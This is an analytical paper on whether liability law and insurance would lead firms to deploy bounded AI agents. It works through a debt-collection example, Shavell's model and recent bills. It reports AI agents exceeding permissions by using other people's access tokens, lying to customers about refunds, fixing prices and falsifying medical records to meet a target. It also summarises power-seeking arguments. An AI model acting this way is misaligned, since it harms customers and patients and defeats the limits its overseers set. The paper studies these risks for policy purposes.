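# Liability and Insurance as Incentives to Deploy Bounded AI Agents

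## Bounded and open-ended agents, and who pays when they do harm

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out a series of actions on a user's behalf, without a person supervising every step. Most current agents combine a large language model with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Companies use them to write code, answer customers, order supplies and chase debts. Agents also make mistakes that cost people money. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation, as the policy analyst Iskandar Haykel recounts in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025).

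Liability law determines whether the victim bears such a loss or a company does. That company is usually the developer, which builds the model or the agent product, or the deployer, which puts the agent to work and sets its task. Either may hold insurance, in which case the insurer pays part of the loss and has its own reasons to care how the agent behaves.

A deployer can give an agent a goal with a limit ("collect these invoices by approved steps, then stop") or a goal without one ("maximise the cash recovered"). An agent with the unlimited goal may earn more but also do more damage. If the deployer expects to pay for that damage, directly or through its insurance premium, the limited goal may be more profitable, and companies would then choose it without a regulator ordering them to. This reasoning depends on several assumptions about law, evidence and money.

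### Limits on the goal, on permissions and on time

A bounded agent is an AI agent whose goal has a stated end point, scope or sufficient level, so it has no reason to do more once it meets that goal. An open-ended agent is told to get as much of something as it can, or is free to choose its own sub-goals, with no level that counts as enough.

The distinction is older than AI agents. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead of the best possible one. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer's behaviour changes when it reaches that level, whereas a maximiser aims at the single best option and has no such level. For example, a bounded agent is finished once it has collected every invoice on its list, but a maximising agent that has collected 95% of the money still has a reason to press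 for the rest.

Agents can be more or less bounded, and the simplicity of a goal is a poor guide to whether it has a limit. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the complexity of an agent's goals and the generality of its abilities as separate graded scales. For example, "raise this number" is a simple goal but open-ended, while "rebuild this accounting system until it passes these tests" is complex but bounded.

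A limit on an agent's goal is different from a limit on its permissions or on its time or steps, though people often confuse them. Permissions determine which tools, data and accounts an agent can technically use and how much it can spend, whatever its goal. A time or step limit stops the agent after, say, an hour or fifty actions, whether or not it has finished. A deployer can set any of these three limits tightly and leave the others loose.

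Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published account of the model's tests, reports two cases in which an agent had a narrow goal but wide permissions. In the first, a user inside the company asked the agent to submit a code change on GitHub. The agent had no login, and instead of asking for one, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it was aware belonged to somebody else, and used it. In the second, staff had deliberately given the agent broad permissions, and it used a token it found on the computer to post in a public Slack channel from its user's account. Both tasks had an obvious end, and the trouble came from what the agent could access while doing them.

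The reverse case is a debt-collection agent told to recover as much cash as possible, whose only tool drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting. Its goal is open-ended, but its reach is very small. The clerk's supervision is a further safeguard, which a deployer can set separately from the agent's goal and tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point with an agent that has almost complete autonomy, running continuously in the background with nobody watching, but can do little because it can call only a calculator.

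An open-ended goal remains open-ended even with a time limit. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for one simulated year. According to Anthropic, the agent is instructed to "do what it takes to maximize profits" and told that its final bank balance is the only measure of success. No balance completes that goal, so the agent has reason to keep trying to earn more until the year ends.

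### Why researchers expect more harm from open-ended goals

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have a general argument for expecting open-ended agents to gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as money, because these raise the chances of success for a very wide range of goals. An agent whose goal has no sufficient level always has a reason to acquire more, while an agent with a bounded goal has one only until it reaches its end point. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalises part of this argument, proving that under certain conditions the best strategies in an idealised decision problem tend to keep options open, including by avoiding shutdown. It also cautions that trained systems rarely follow optimal strategies and that the theorems do not prove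 real agents will seek power.

The argument about side effects starts from the difficulty of specifying everything a person cares about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who faces this difficulty, so the agent optimises a rough substitute for the designer's real preferences. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined only by outcomes tends to produce catastrophic results, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Its proposed remedy is to limit the agent's capability, and the right limit also yields valuable outcomes. The paper contrasts outcome-based objectives with ones that judge the agent's actions directly. A bounded task will often judge actions in this way, by requiring the agent to use only approved steps.

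A stopping point may also make an agent easier to interrupt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents have an incentive to treat human override as a drawback, but concedes that this assumes maximisation. An agent that stops optimising at a threshold may never take the override into account.

Some philosophers think the resource-seeking argument proves much less than its proponents believe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he values other things too. He adds that language models, unlike the simple game-playing systems in many of the standard examples, usually understand that an instruction such as "cure cancer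 as quickly as possible" does not permit them to do whatever it takes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the argument but finds that it often predicts little, because many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring.

Most of this dispute concerns catastrophe, but an unpaid refund or a falsified record is enough for a liability claim. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested for misconduct on that smaller scale by giving 12 models 40 simulated workplace tasks, each with rules to follow and a performance target that conflicted with them. The share of runs in which the agent deliberately broke the rules ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20, and most models broke them in at least a quarter of runs. Capping every run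 at 50 steps did not prevent these violations. The researchers warn against reading the percentages as rates of misconduct in real deployments.

One of their scenarios suggests that a finite target does not make an agent safe by itself. The agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but the database held only 30, plus 25 whose test results fell just outside the limit. One model called the 25 results data-entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote them. It falsified medical records because it could not meet the target honestly. A safe bound must therefore also let the agent stop when it has not met its target.

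The goal in Vending-Bench is closer to open-ended. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix prices with its competitors and lied to customers about refunds. Its written reasoning about one $3.50 refund included the thought that "every dollar matters". Anthropic was not certain how much the wording of the instructions contributed to this behaviour, but cautioned developers about telling this model to focus entirely on maximising a narrow measure of success. Behaviour also depends on the model. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) covers a later competition in which all the agents had the same mission, to make more money than their rivals. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying $655.

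Neither experiment tested the same model on the same job with and without a limit on the goal, which is the comparison courts and insurers would find most useful. The evidence makes it plausible that open-ended goals lead to more harm on average, but it doesn't show how much more, and the amount probably varies widely between models.

### Negligence, strict liability, products liability and insurance

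The most relevant rules here are in tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation even from someone with whom they have no contract. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper on agents and liability, notes that tort claims typically require material damage, whereas agents may often cause immaterial harm or "pure economic loss", such as lost earnings from a missed job opportunity. The victim must also work out whether to sue the company that trained the model, the one that built the product or the one that deployed it. The right defendant is sometimes easy to identify. Haykel reports that when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline, as deployer, responsible for the information on its website. Interface proposes that responsibility should shift towards developers as agents become more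 autonomous and users lose control over them.

Negligence is liability only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove that the defendant took less care than a reasonably prudent person would have in the same circumstances, and that this caused the harm. Foreseeability matters a great deal, because the defendant probably had a duty to guard against a type of harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. Judges look to industry standards, published research and official guidance to decide what reasonable care required, so the standard changes as knowledge of a technology grows. The standard for AI agents is still unsettled. Interface gives the example of an agent that misreads its instructions, where a court would have to ask whether the user should have written a better prompt or the developer should have built an agent that copes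 with ambiguous ones.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm they caused, even if they were careful. The victim has to prove causation but not carelessness. It usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and the textbook case is blasting with explosives. Economists who study tort law distinguish the care level (how carefully someone does a thing) from the activity level (how much of it they do, if any). Negligence liability mostly affects the care level, while strict liability affects both, because even a careful company has to pay for the accidents that still happen and may decide that the activity is not worth it.

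Products liability applies to the maker or seller of a defective product, so for agents it mainly concerns the developer. A product may be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because a warning is missing, or because of a design defect, which is a flaw in the design of every unit that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. To prove a design defect, many American courts require the plaintiff to show that the maker should have used a safer and practicable design, called a reasonable alternative design. However, an agent may not count as a product. Haykel notes that US jurisdictions typically class standalone software as a service, though he sees signs that this may be changing.

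In return for a premium, a liability insurer covers damages the policyholder owes other people, up to a stated limit, and usually the cost of legal defence. The policyholder first pays part of the loss, called the deductible. The premium has to cover the insurer's expected losses, expenses and profit. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price, and an exclusion is a policy term that removes a kind of loss from cover. Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, since a deployer that pays the same premium whatever its agent does has little reason to restrict the agent. It can also strengthen that effect if premiums rise with risk. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes basing premiums on how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its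 goals. None of these is quite the same as having a stopping point, because a bounded agent can be very persistent until it reaches one.

### The invoice-collecting firm

Suppose a firm uses an agent to collect its unpaid invoices and can choose between two versions of the task, both with the same permissions. The figures are invented.

| | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Send approved reminders and offer payment plans on listed accounts; stop after 60 days | "Maximise cash recovered" |
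| Yearly earnings, before paying for any harm | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Expected yearly harm to others | $10,000 | $60,000 |

The harm falls mostly on the people and businesses that receive the demands. Some have already paid or dispute the bill for good reason. A message threatening a lawsuit that the firm had no right to bring may lead others to pay the firm with money they owed to somebody else. It makes sense that the open-ended figure is higher, because invoices still unpaid after 60 days are likely to be disputed or owed by people who are short of money, and collecting more of them takes more pressure. Adding "within 60 days" to the open-ended task would not help much, since it would give the agent a reason to press harder in less time.

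Expected harm is an average, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. An expected harm of $60,000 a year could mean six hundred people losing $100 each, or a 1% chance of a single $6 million loss. A court, an insurer and a small firm with little in the bank would each see these as quite different risks.

The open-ended agent brings the firm an extra $30,000 and costs other people an extra $50,000. A firm that pays for none of the harm will choose the open-ended agent. Let *s* be the share of the expected harm that the firm expects to pay for, which is the same for both agents. The bounded agent then leaves the firm with $100,000 − $10,000*s*, and the open-ended agent leaves it with $130,000 − $60,000*s*. The bounded agent is more profitable when $50,000*s* is greater than $30,000. On these figures, partial liability is enough to make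 the firm choose the bounded agent if the firm expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that liability and insurance will push companies towards bounded agents needs four things to be true:

1. Deployers expect to pay for the harm their agents cause.
2. Open-ended agents cause more payable harm than bounded agents do.
3. Courts or insurers can tell the two kinds of agent apart, or can at least tell their losses apart.
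4. The extra cost of an open-ended agent exceeds the extra profit it brings.

The first premise depends on the legal rule, so it comes up in the sections on strict liability, negligence and design defects. It is weakest when deployers cannot pay or cannot be found, and when harm is spread thinly across many people or is too large to insure. Later sections cover these cases. The experiments above support the second premise, but it is harder to satisfy because the harm must be "payable". A victim has to link the loss to the agent and, under some rules, to the goal itself, as discussed in the section on causation.

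The sections on what a court can learn about an agent's goal, what insurers ask, and whether insurers can price the difference bear on the third premise. Its second half matters because an insurer that hasn't read the agent's instructions could still charge a firm more after a bad year, based only on its record of claims. The fourth premise holds in the invoice example when *s* is above 0.6, but only because of the numbers chosen. The sections on strict liability and on insurers' pricing work through the comparison, and the history of what firms did when their liability or premiums rose gives some idea of how real companies respond.

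## How strict liability changes the choice between the two kinds of agent

The invoicing firm does better with the bounded agent if it expects to pay for more than 60% of the harm. A firm that takes reasonable care expects to pay for none of the harm that still happens under negligence, but for all of it under strict liability if victims sue and can prove the cause. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) set out the model that explains why this difference matters, and later work on robots and AI builds on it.

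### Shavell's model

In the simplest version, there is an injurer, whose activity can cause accidents, and a victim, who can do nothing to prevent them. The injurer chooses a care level, *x*, and an activity level, *y*. For a driver, care includes keeping to a safe speed, and the activity level is the number of miles driven. Each unit of activity causes victims an expected loss of *l*(*x*), which falls as care rises. The injurer's benefit from the activity, after subtracting the cost of care, is *a*(*x*, *y*). Shavell measures social welfare, *W*, as the injurer's benefit minus the victims' expected losses:

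*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* · *l*(*x*)

Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the losses, so the amount the injurer has left equals *W*. The care and activity levels that are best for the injurer are therefore also best for the two parties combined.

Shavell assumes that under negligence the injurer takes due care, the standard set by the court, because this costs less than being liable. The injurer then keeps the whole of *a*(*x*, *y*), and the victims bear the losses from accidents that still happen. More activity causes more of these accidents, but the injurer doesn't pay for them and so keeps adding activity until another unit brings no benefit. It would be better to stop earlier, when the benefit of another unit just covers the harm it does.

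Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a careful car trip that costs the driver $50 in care and causes $70 of expected harm to others. The trip is worth making only if the driver values it at more than $120. A careful driver who values it at $80 will make it under negligence, considering only the $50, but not under strict liability, where the driver must also pay for the harm.

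Courts could in theory include the activity level in due care, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive, and Shavell doubts they are competent to. They could instead partly compensate by demanding extra care, which makes the activity less attractive. In this version of the model, negligence is still worse than strict liability but better than no liability.

When the injurer is a business, the effect works through prices. Taxi companies under strict liability have to charge enough to cover pedestrians' injuries, so people take fewer taxis. If the victims are instead customers who know the risk, they treat the expected loss as part of the price and buy less even under negligence. The people who receive the invoicing firm's demands are often its customers, but few of them will have thought about how its software chases late payments when they chose a supplier.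 The version of the model in which the victims are strangers therefore probably fits them better.

Shavell also finds that when victims can reduce the risk themselves, no liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability, with a defence against careless victims, is the better choice when limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims' activity. That seems true of invoices, since someone who has already paid a bill can do little to avoid a mistaken demand for it.

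### The firm's choice under each rule

Suppose the firm's earnings figures already include the cost of due care, and the harm figures show the harm that remains despite it. According to Shavell, the activity level causes trouble in the model only because courts leave it out of due care, and any other decision they leave out, such as a company's spending on safety research, will cause the same trouble. Choosing an agent's goal is not quite the same as choosing an activity level, but courts might leave it out too. A court might check whether the agent's letters were accurate and whether staff dealt with complaints, without considering whether the firm should have told the agent to maximise cash. The next section looks at whether negligence can in fact cover that choice.

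The table gives what the firm keeps each year after paying any damages.

| | Bounded agent | Open-ended agent | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with due care taken | $100,000 | $130,000 | Open-ended |
| Strict liability | $90,000 | $70,000 | Bounded |
| Strict liability, if the open-ended agent earns $170,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 | Open-ended |

Strict liability reverses the firm's choice because the extra harm now falls on the firm instead of its victims.

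In the last row, the firm still chooses the open-ended agent under strict liability. By Shavell's measure this is the right result, because the firm could compensate every victim in full and still be $20,000 better off than with the bounded agent. His measure does not depend on who gains and who loses. Applying it here also requires counting the firm's earnings as a gain to society, which overstates the gain from debt collection, since part of the money recovered has only moved from the debtor to the firm.

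In general, under strict liability the bounded agent wins when the extra harm that the firm must pay for is greater than the extra profit. Writing *E* for earnings and *H* for payable harm, the condition is:

*H*(open-ended) − *H*(bounded) > *E*(open-ended) − *E*(bounded)

The original figures satisfy this condition, because $50,000 is greater than $30,000. If the open-ended agent earns $170,000, the extra profit is $70,000 and the condition fails.

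Strict liability can work without the court knowing anything about the agent's goal. Shavell points out that, causation aside, a court applying strict liability needs to know only the size of the harm. His example is a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because a plaintiff would struggle to prove that it clearly needed a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm weighs the price of a new crane against the accidents it would prevent, whether or not a judge could do the same. Similarly, a firm may know from its own records that telling an agent to "maximise cash recovered" leads to more wrongful demands. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to act on that knowledge even if no court could discover it.

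### Reducing the harm without changing the goal

Strict liability charges for harm, not for ambition. A firm can therefore reduce what it pays while leaving the agent's goal open-ended.

The firm could take more care with the open-ended agent. Suppose a part-time clerk costs $15,000 a year and reduces the agent's expected harm from $60,000 to $20,000 by checking every demand before it goes out. The firm then keeps $95,000, more than the $90,000 it would keep with the bounded agent. Under negligence, it would hire the clerk only if a court was likely to count this check as part of due care.

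The firm could also use the open-ended agent on fewer invoices. Suppose large companies owe some of the invoices and individuals owe the rest. The agent earns $105,000 and causes $10,000 of harm collecting from the companies, and earns $25,000 and causes $50,000 of harm collecting from the individuals. These add up to the original totals. A strictly liable firm would stop using the agent on individuals and keep $95,000 from the companies. It might give the individuals' accounts to a bounded agent or write off the debts.

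Shavell expects the same mixture of responses in other industries. He predicts that railways strictly liable for accidents with dangerous cargo would train staff better, modernise their tank cars and charge more. Some customers would then switch to pipelines, find nearer suppliers or use less dangerous materials.

A clerk or a shorter list of accounts may serve the people receiving the demands as well as a bounded agent would. These responses are less satisfactory to someone who wants agents to have stopping points because of the resource-seeking argument, since the firm still runs an agent for which no amount of money is enough. Strict liability addresses that concern only to the extent that the agent's resource-seeking causes harm for which the firm must pay damages.

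### Benefits that the firm does not receive

The main objection to strict liability is that it makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that this problem is especially serious for the general-purpose models behind current agents, because they have so many uses for so many people. He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often, and many people with ordinary questions would not get answers.

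The same thing can happen to the invoicing firm. Suppose the open-ended agent also benefits third parties by $30,000 a year, perhaps because the firm can pay its own suppliers on time, and the bounded agent doesn't benefit them at all. Counting everybody, the open-ended agent is worth $100,000 (130 + 30 − 60) and the bounded agent $90,000. But the firm does not receive the extra $30,000, so it still compares $70,000 with $90,000 and picks the bounded agent, which is worse overall.

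Negligence would produce the better result here, but only by luck, because the careful firm would choose the open-ended agent even if third parties gained nothing. On these figures, the open-ended agent is better for society only if third parties gain more than $20,000, and neither liability rule gives the firm a reason to find out whether they do.

Shavell accepts that neither rule is ideal here. If a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings other people $1,000 of benefit, the blasting firm should bear a net cost of $4,000. The firm pays $5,000 under strict liability but nothing under negligence if it was careful. He proposes combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy. In the invoice example, a $30,000 subsidy would raise the open-ended agent's value to the firm from $70,000 to $100,000, and the firm would make the right choice.

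This only works if the subsidy goes to the right activity. A general subsidy of $30,000 for using AI would add the same amount to the firm's payoff from either agent and leave its choice unchanged. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to block particular answers that might lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, a government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a scheme or to run it well.

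The law professor Gabriel Weil offers another defence in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). He argues that if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at about the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when its expected cost approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution. However, this assumes that customers pay developers roughly what AI is worth to everyone, an assumption Ramakrishnan rejects. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as a likely example of a very beneficial product that liability has driven off the market or made scarcer. He also expects strict liability to influence which markets developers enter. A chatbot for the public, some of whom will have mental-health problems, exposes its developer to more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses.

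Ramakrishnan's objection seems strong for developers of general-purpose models and weaker for deployers like the invoicing firm. A firm that uses an agent to collect its own debts probably receives most of the benefit. Strict liability would lead to the wrong choice only if the gain to third parties reached two-thirds of the extra $30,000 of profit. The objection would be stronger for a hospital that used an agent to find patients who had missed a cancer test, because much of the benefit would go to the patients. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives poor incentives to companies that could not pay for the worst outcomes, a problem covered in the section on deployers who cannot pay.

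### Making the developer pay for what remains

Legislators could put strict liability on the developer instead of the firm that sets the goal. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a version called manufacturer residual liability. Operators pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and careless victims bear their own losses. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

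Their reason is that the manufacturer controls the robot's design, and a court can rarely tell how much research into safety would have been enough. In their model the expected accident loss is:

(*wz* / *r*) · *p*(*x*, *y*) · *L*

Here *w* and *z* are the activity levels of the operator and the victim, *x* and *y* are their care levels, *p* is the probability of an accident at those levels of care, and *L* is the size of the loss. The manufacturer's research spending, *r*, divides the whole expression because a safer design reduces the risk every time someone uses the robot. A manufacturer that pays this loss will spend on research until the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar.

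The drawback is that careful operators now pay for no accidents, so they use their robots too much, which is the problem Shavell found with negligence. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could correct this by charging a fee for each unit of use, equal to the liability that the use creates. The fee could be per mile for a self-driving car or per operation for a surgical robot. Operators would then account for the harm and cut back to the best level of use. Guerra and colleagues put the residual liability on manufacturers because they think operators would find it harder to pass costs to manufacturers than the reverse.

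The invoicing firm's choice depends on how the developer sets this fee. A flat licence fee is the same for both versions of the task, so the firm still earns $30,000 more by telling the agent to maximise. A fee for each invoice has the same effect if both agents work through the same list. The firm changes its choice only if the developer charges according to the harm that each goal tends to cause. With fees of $60,000 for the open-ended task and $10,000 for the bounded one, the firm again earns $70,000 from the open-ended task and $90,000 from the bounded one. To set such fees, the developer would have to know what task the firm had given the agent and how risky that kind of task was. A developer that could not work this out might prefer to sell only agents with built-in stopping points, and residual liability would then lead to the use of bounded agents without the deployer choosing them.

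The model applies only to robots over which a human operator has some control. This includes highly autonomous robots if the operator still decides their objectives. An agent that collects invoices on a firm's instructions probably fits, but one that chooses its own sub-goals with nobody able to intervene may not.

### Where strict liability for AI is law

Running an invoice-collecting agent is very unlikely to count as abnormally dangerous, the usual ground for strict liability in American courts. According to Shavell, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. The agent's harm is mostly financial, and collecting debts is a common business activity. Shavell would abolish the common-use condition, which he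 has not found in any other country. Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful and poorly understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous. But according to Ramakrishnan, courts have generally refused to apply this kind of liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to those that use them.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If a high-risk AI system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim (Lao Dong, *Exemption from compensation for damage arising from high-risk artificial intelligence systems*). The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer if their contract allows it (Conventus Law). A firm that uses an agent to collect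 its invoices would be a deployer under the law's definition (English text published by LuatVietnam, 2025).

This is close to the strict liability in Shavell's model, because the party that sets the agent's task pays for harm even when it has complied. However, the rule covers only high-risk systems, which may not include an invoice agent.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI, regardless of fault, as Inside Privacy explains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Because the product must be defective, the directive does not make a manufacturer pay for every accident its agent causes.

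Several bills in the United States would extend liability beyond existing law, mostly for developers. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system does something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. The developer would not be liable if the user intended the conduct or caused it through negligence, or if the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same work. Under the standard-of-care defence, victims would still bear the harm that even a careful debt collector causes, as they do under negligence. A New York bill has similar defences and covers injuries to people other than the model's users, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). It applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

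In Illinois, the General Assembly's proposed *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026) would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. Another Illinois bill, which OpenAI supports, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophic harm, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). In Congress, two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people bring product-liability claims against both developers and deployers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Bills that do not pass before a legislature's session ends normally lapse.

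The proposal that comes closest to rewarding limits is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for state legislatures. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It exempts any model "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting. This exemption depends on the model rather than the goal, so a general-purpose model would probably not qualify just because a firm had given it a bounded task. The bill also exempts independent deployers, so the firm that writes the agent's goal would pay nothing under it.

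## Whether giving an agent an open-ended goal can be negligent

Strict liability rarely covers an ordinary business agent, so most people harmed by the invoicing firm's agent would have to sue for negligence. In the earlier comparison, the careful firm kept $130,000 with the open-ended agent because the court ignored its instruction to maximise cash. If a court finds the instruction itself careless, the firm must pay for the harm and keeps only $70,000. With the bounded agent it keeps $100,000, because a careful firm still pays nothing for accidents. The bounded agent therefore leaves the firm $30,000 better off, compared with $20,000 under strict liability, where the firm also pays for the bounded agent's accidents.

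The firm has to guess what a court will decide. The probability that a court calls the instruction careless is *p*. If every victim sues, the open-ended agent is worth $130,000 − $60,000*p*, so the bounded agent is more profitable when *p* is above 50%. If the court makes the firm pay only for the extra $50,000 of harm the instruction caused, the threshold rises to 60%.

### Whether courts judge the decision to take a risk

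Gabriel Weil thinks courts will rarely examine decisions of this kind. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) notes that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, he expects courts to check whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built a system with certain high-level features. His July 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, goes further. Weil argues there that if an AI system causes harm through behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

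Ramakrishnan disagrees. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can count either as too much of an activity or as carelessness in carrying it out, and he finds the second description more natural. He cites Gilles's *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels* (1992) for the point that many risky decisions fit both descriptions. Sending a fifth demand to someone who disputes a bill could likewise count as too much collecting or as careless collecting.

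He also argues that the decision to do something at all can be negligent, and cites two cases. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Saylor (2014), writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, held that negligence claims against drug companies are not limited to impurities and inadequate warnings. The court described duties ranging from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the drug off the market. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground, and Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk.

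A plaintiff could not easily use either case against the invoicing firm. Miss Stone lost because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) warned that *Lance* is narrower than some of its language suggests, and the duty to stop selling applies to a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. Few people would call a debt-collecting agent that dangerous. But a plaintiff would not need to claim that it was, since the complaint would be that the firm could have collected its invoices with a bounded agent.

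That makes the choice of goal look more like a question of care than the decision to run an agent does. Weil's SUV example is a counterexample, because the driver could also have made the trip in a smaller car. Ramakrishnan explains that in such cases judges defer to social norms, under which the ordinary risks of driving are acceptable but releasing a potentially dangerous AI system is not. But norms could also favour the invoicing firm. Managers have long told human debt collectors to recover as much as they can, so a judge may see nothing unusual in giving an agent the same instruction. The plaintiff would have to show that an agent is less likely than a person to understand the instruction's unstated limits.

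If a judge lets the case reach a jury, the distinction between care and activity may not matter much. California's standard instructions tell jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, and do not mention activity levels. Judges can still stop a case earlier by ruling that the defendant owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find carelessness. In every case Ramakrishnan found in which an AI developer was sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, not that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour.

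Ramakrishnan's argument about what courts can do seems stronger than Weil's, but Weil may still be right about what they usually do, especially when the defendant is an ordinary business using a common product in a common way.

### What would make the instruction look careless

The plaintiff's case would be strongest if the firm already knew the agent could fail in this way. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that users should bear more responsibility the better they can judge a system's risks. His example is a doctor who uses an AI tool fully aware of its error rate. The invoicing firm would be in a similar position if it had read Anthropic's caution about giving Claude Opus 4.6 a narrow maximising goal, or if its own customers had already complained about false threats. After repeated complaints, a reasonable manager would expect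 more false threats, even if the first might have been a surprise.

Without that history, foreseeability is a serious obstacle. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, predicted that people injured through the use of AI would regularly lose under existing negligence law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement when autonomous agents cause personal injury, but this would not help someone who lost only money. Firms may also avoid finding out what their agents do. Ramakrishnan notes that a company's investigation of a danger can prove its diligence, but can also give plaintiffs evidence that it knew about the danger.

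An industry standard could make a finding of negligence more predictable. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A standard of giving every agent a stopping point would therefore raise *p* considerably. Common practice can also protect defendants. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that under the English *Bolam* rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts, provided the practice survives logical scrutiny. If specialists in debt collection came to accept open-ended agents, a rule like this would make those specialists harder to sue.

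A plaintiff could also argue that the firm left out an inexpensive limit. Under the Learned Hand test, which Herbosch describes, a defendant is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. Adding "stop after 60 days" to an instruction costs nothing in itself, but the firm loses the money that the agent would have collected after that. The table applies the test to the invoice example, including the option of paying a clerk $15,000 a year to check every demand.

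| Precaution | Cost to the firm | Expected harm prevented | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bounded agent instead | $30,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The same, if the open-ended agent earns $170,000 | $70,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Keep the open-ended agent and hire the clerk | $15,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Use the bounded agent instead of the open-ended agent with a clerk | $15,000 | $10,000 | No |

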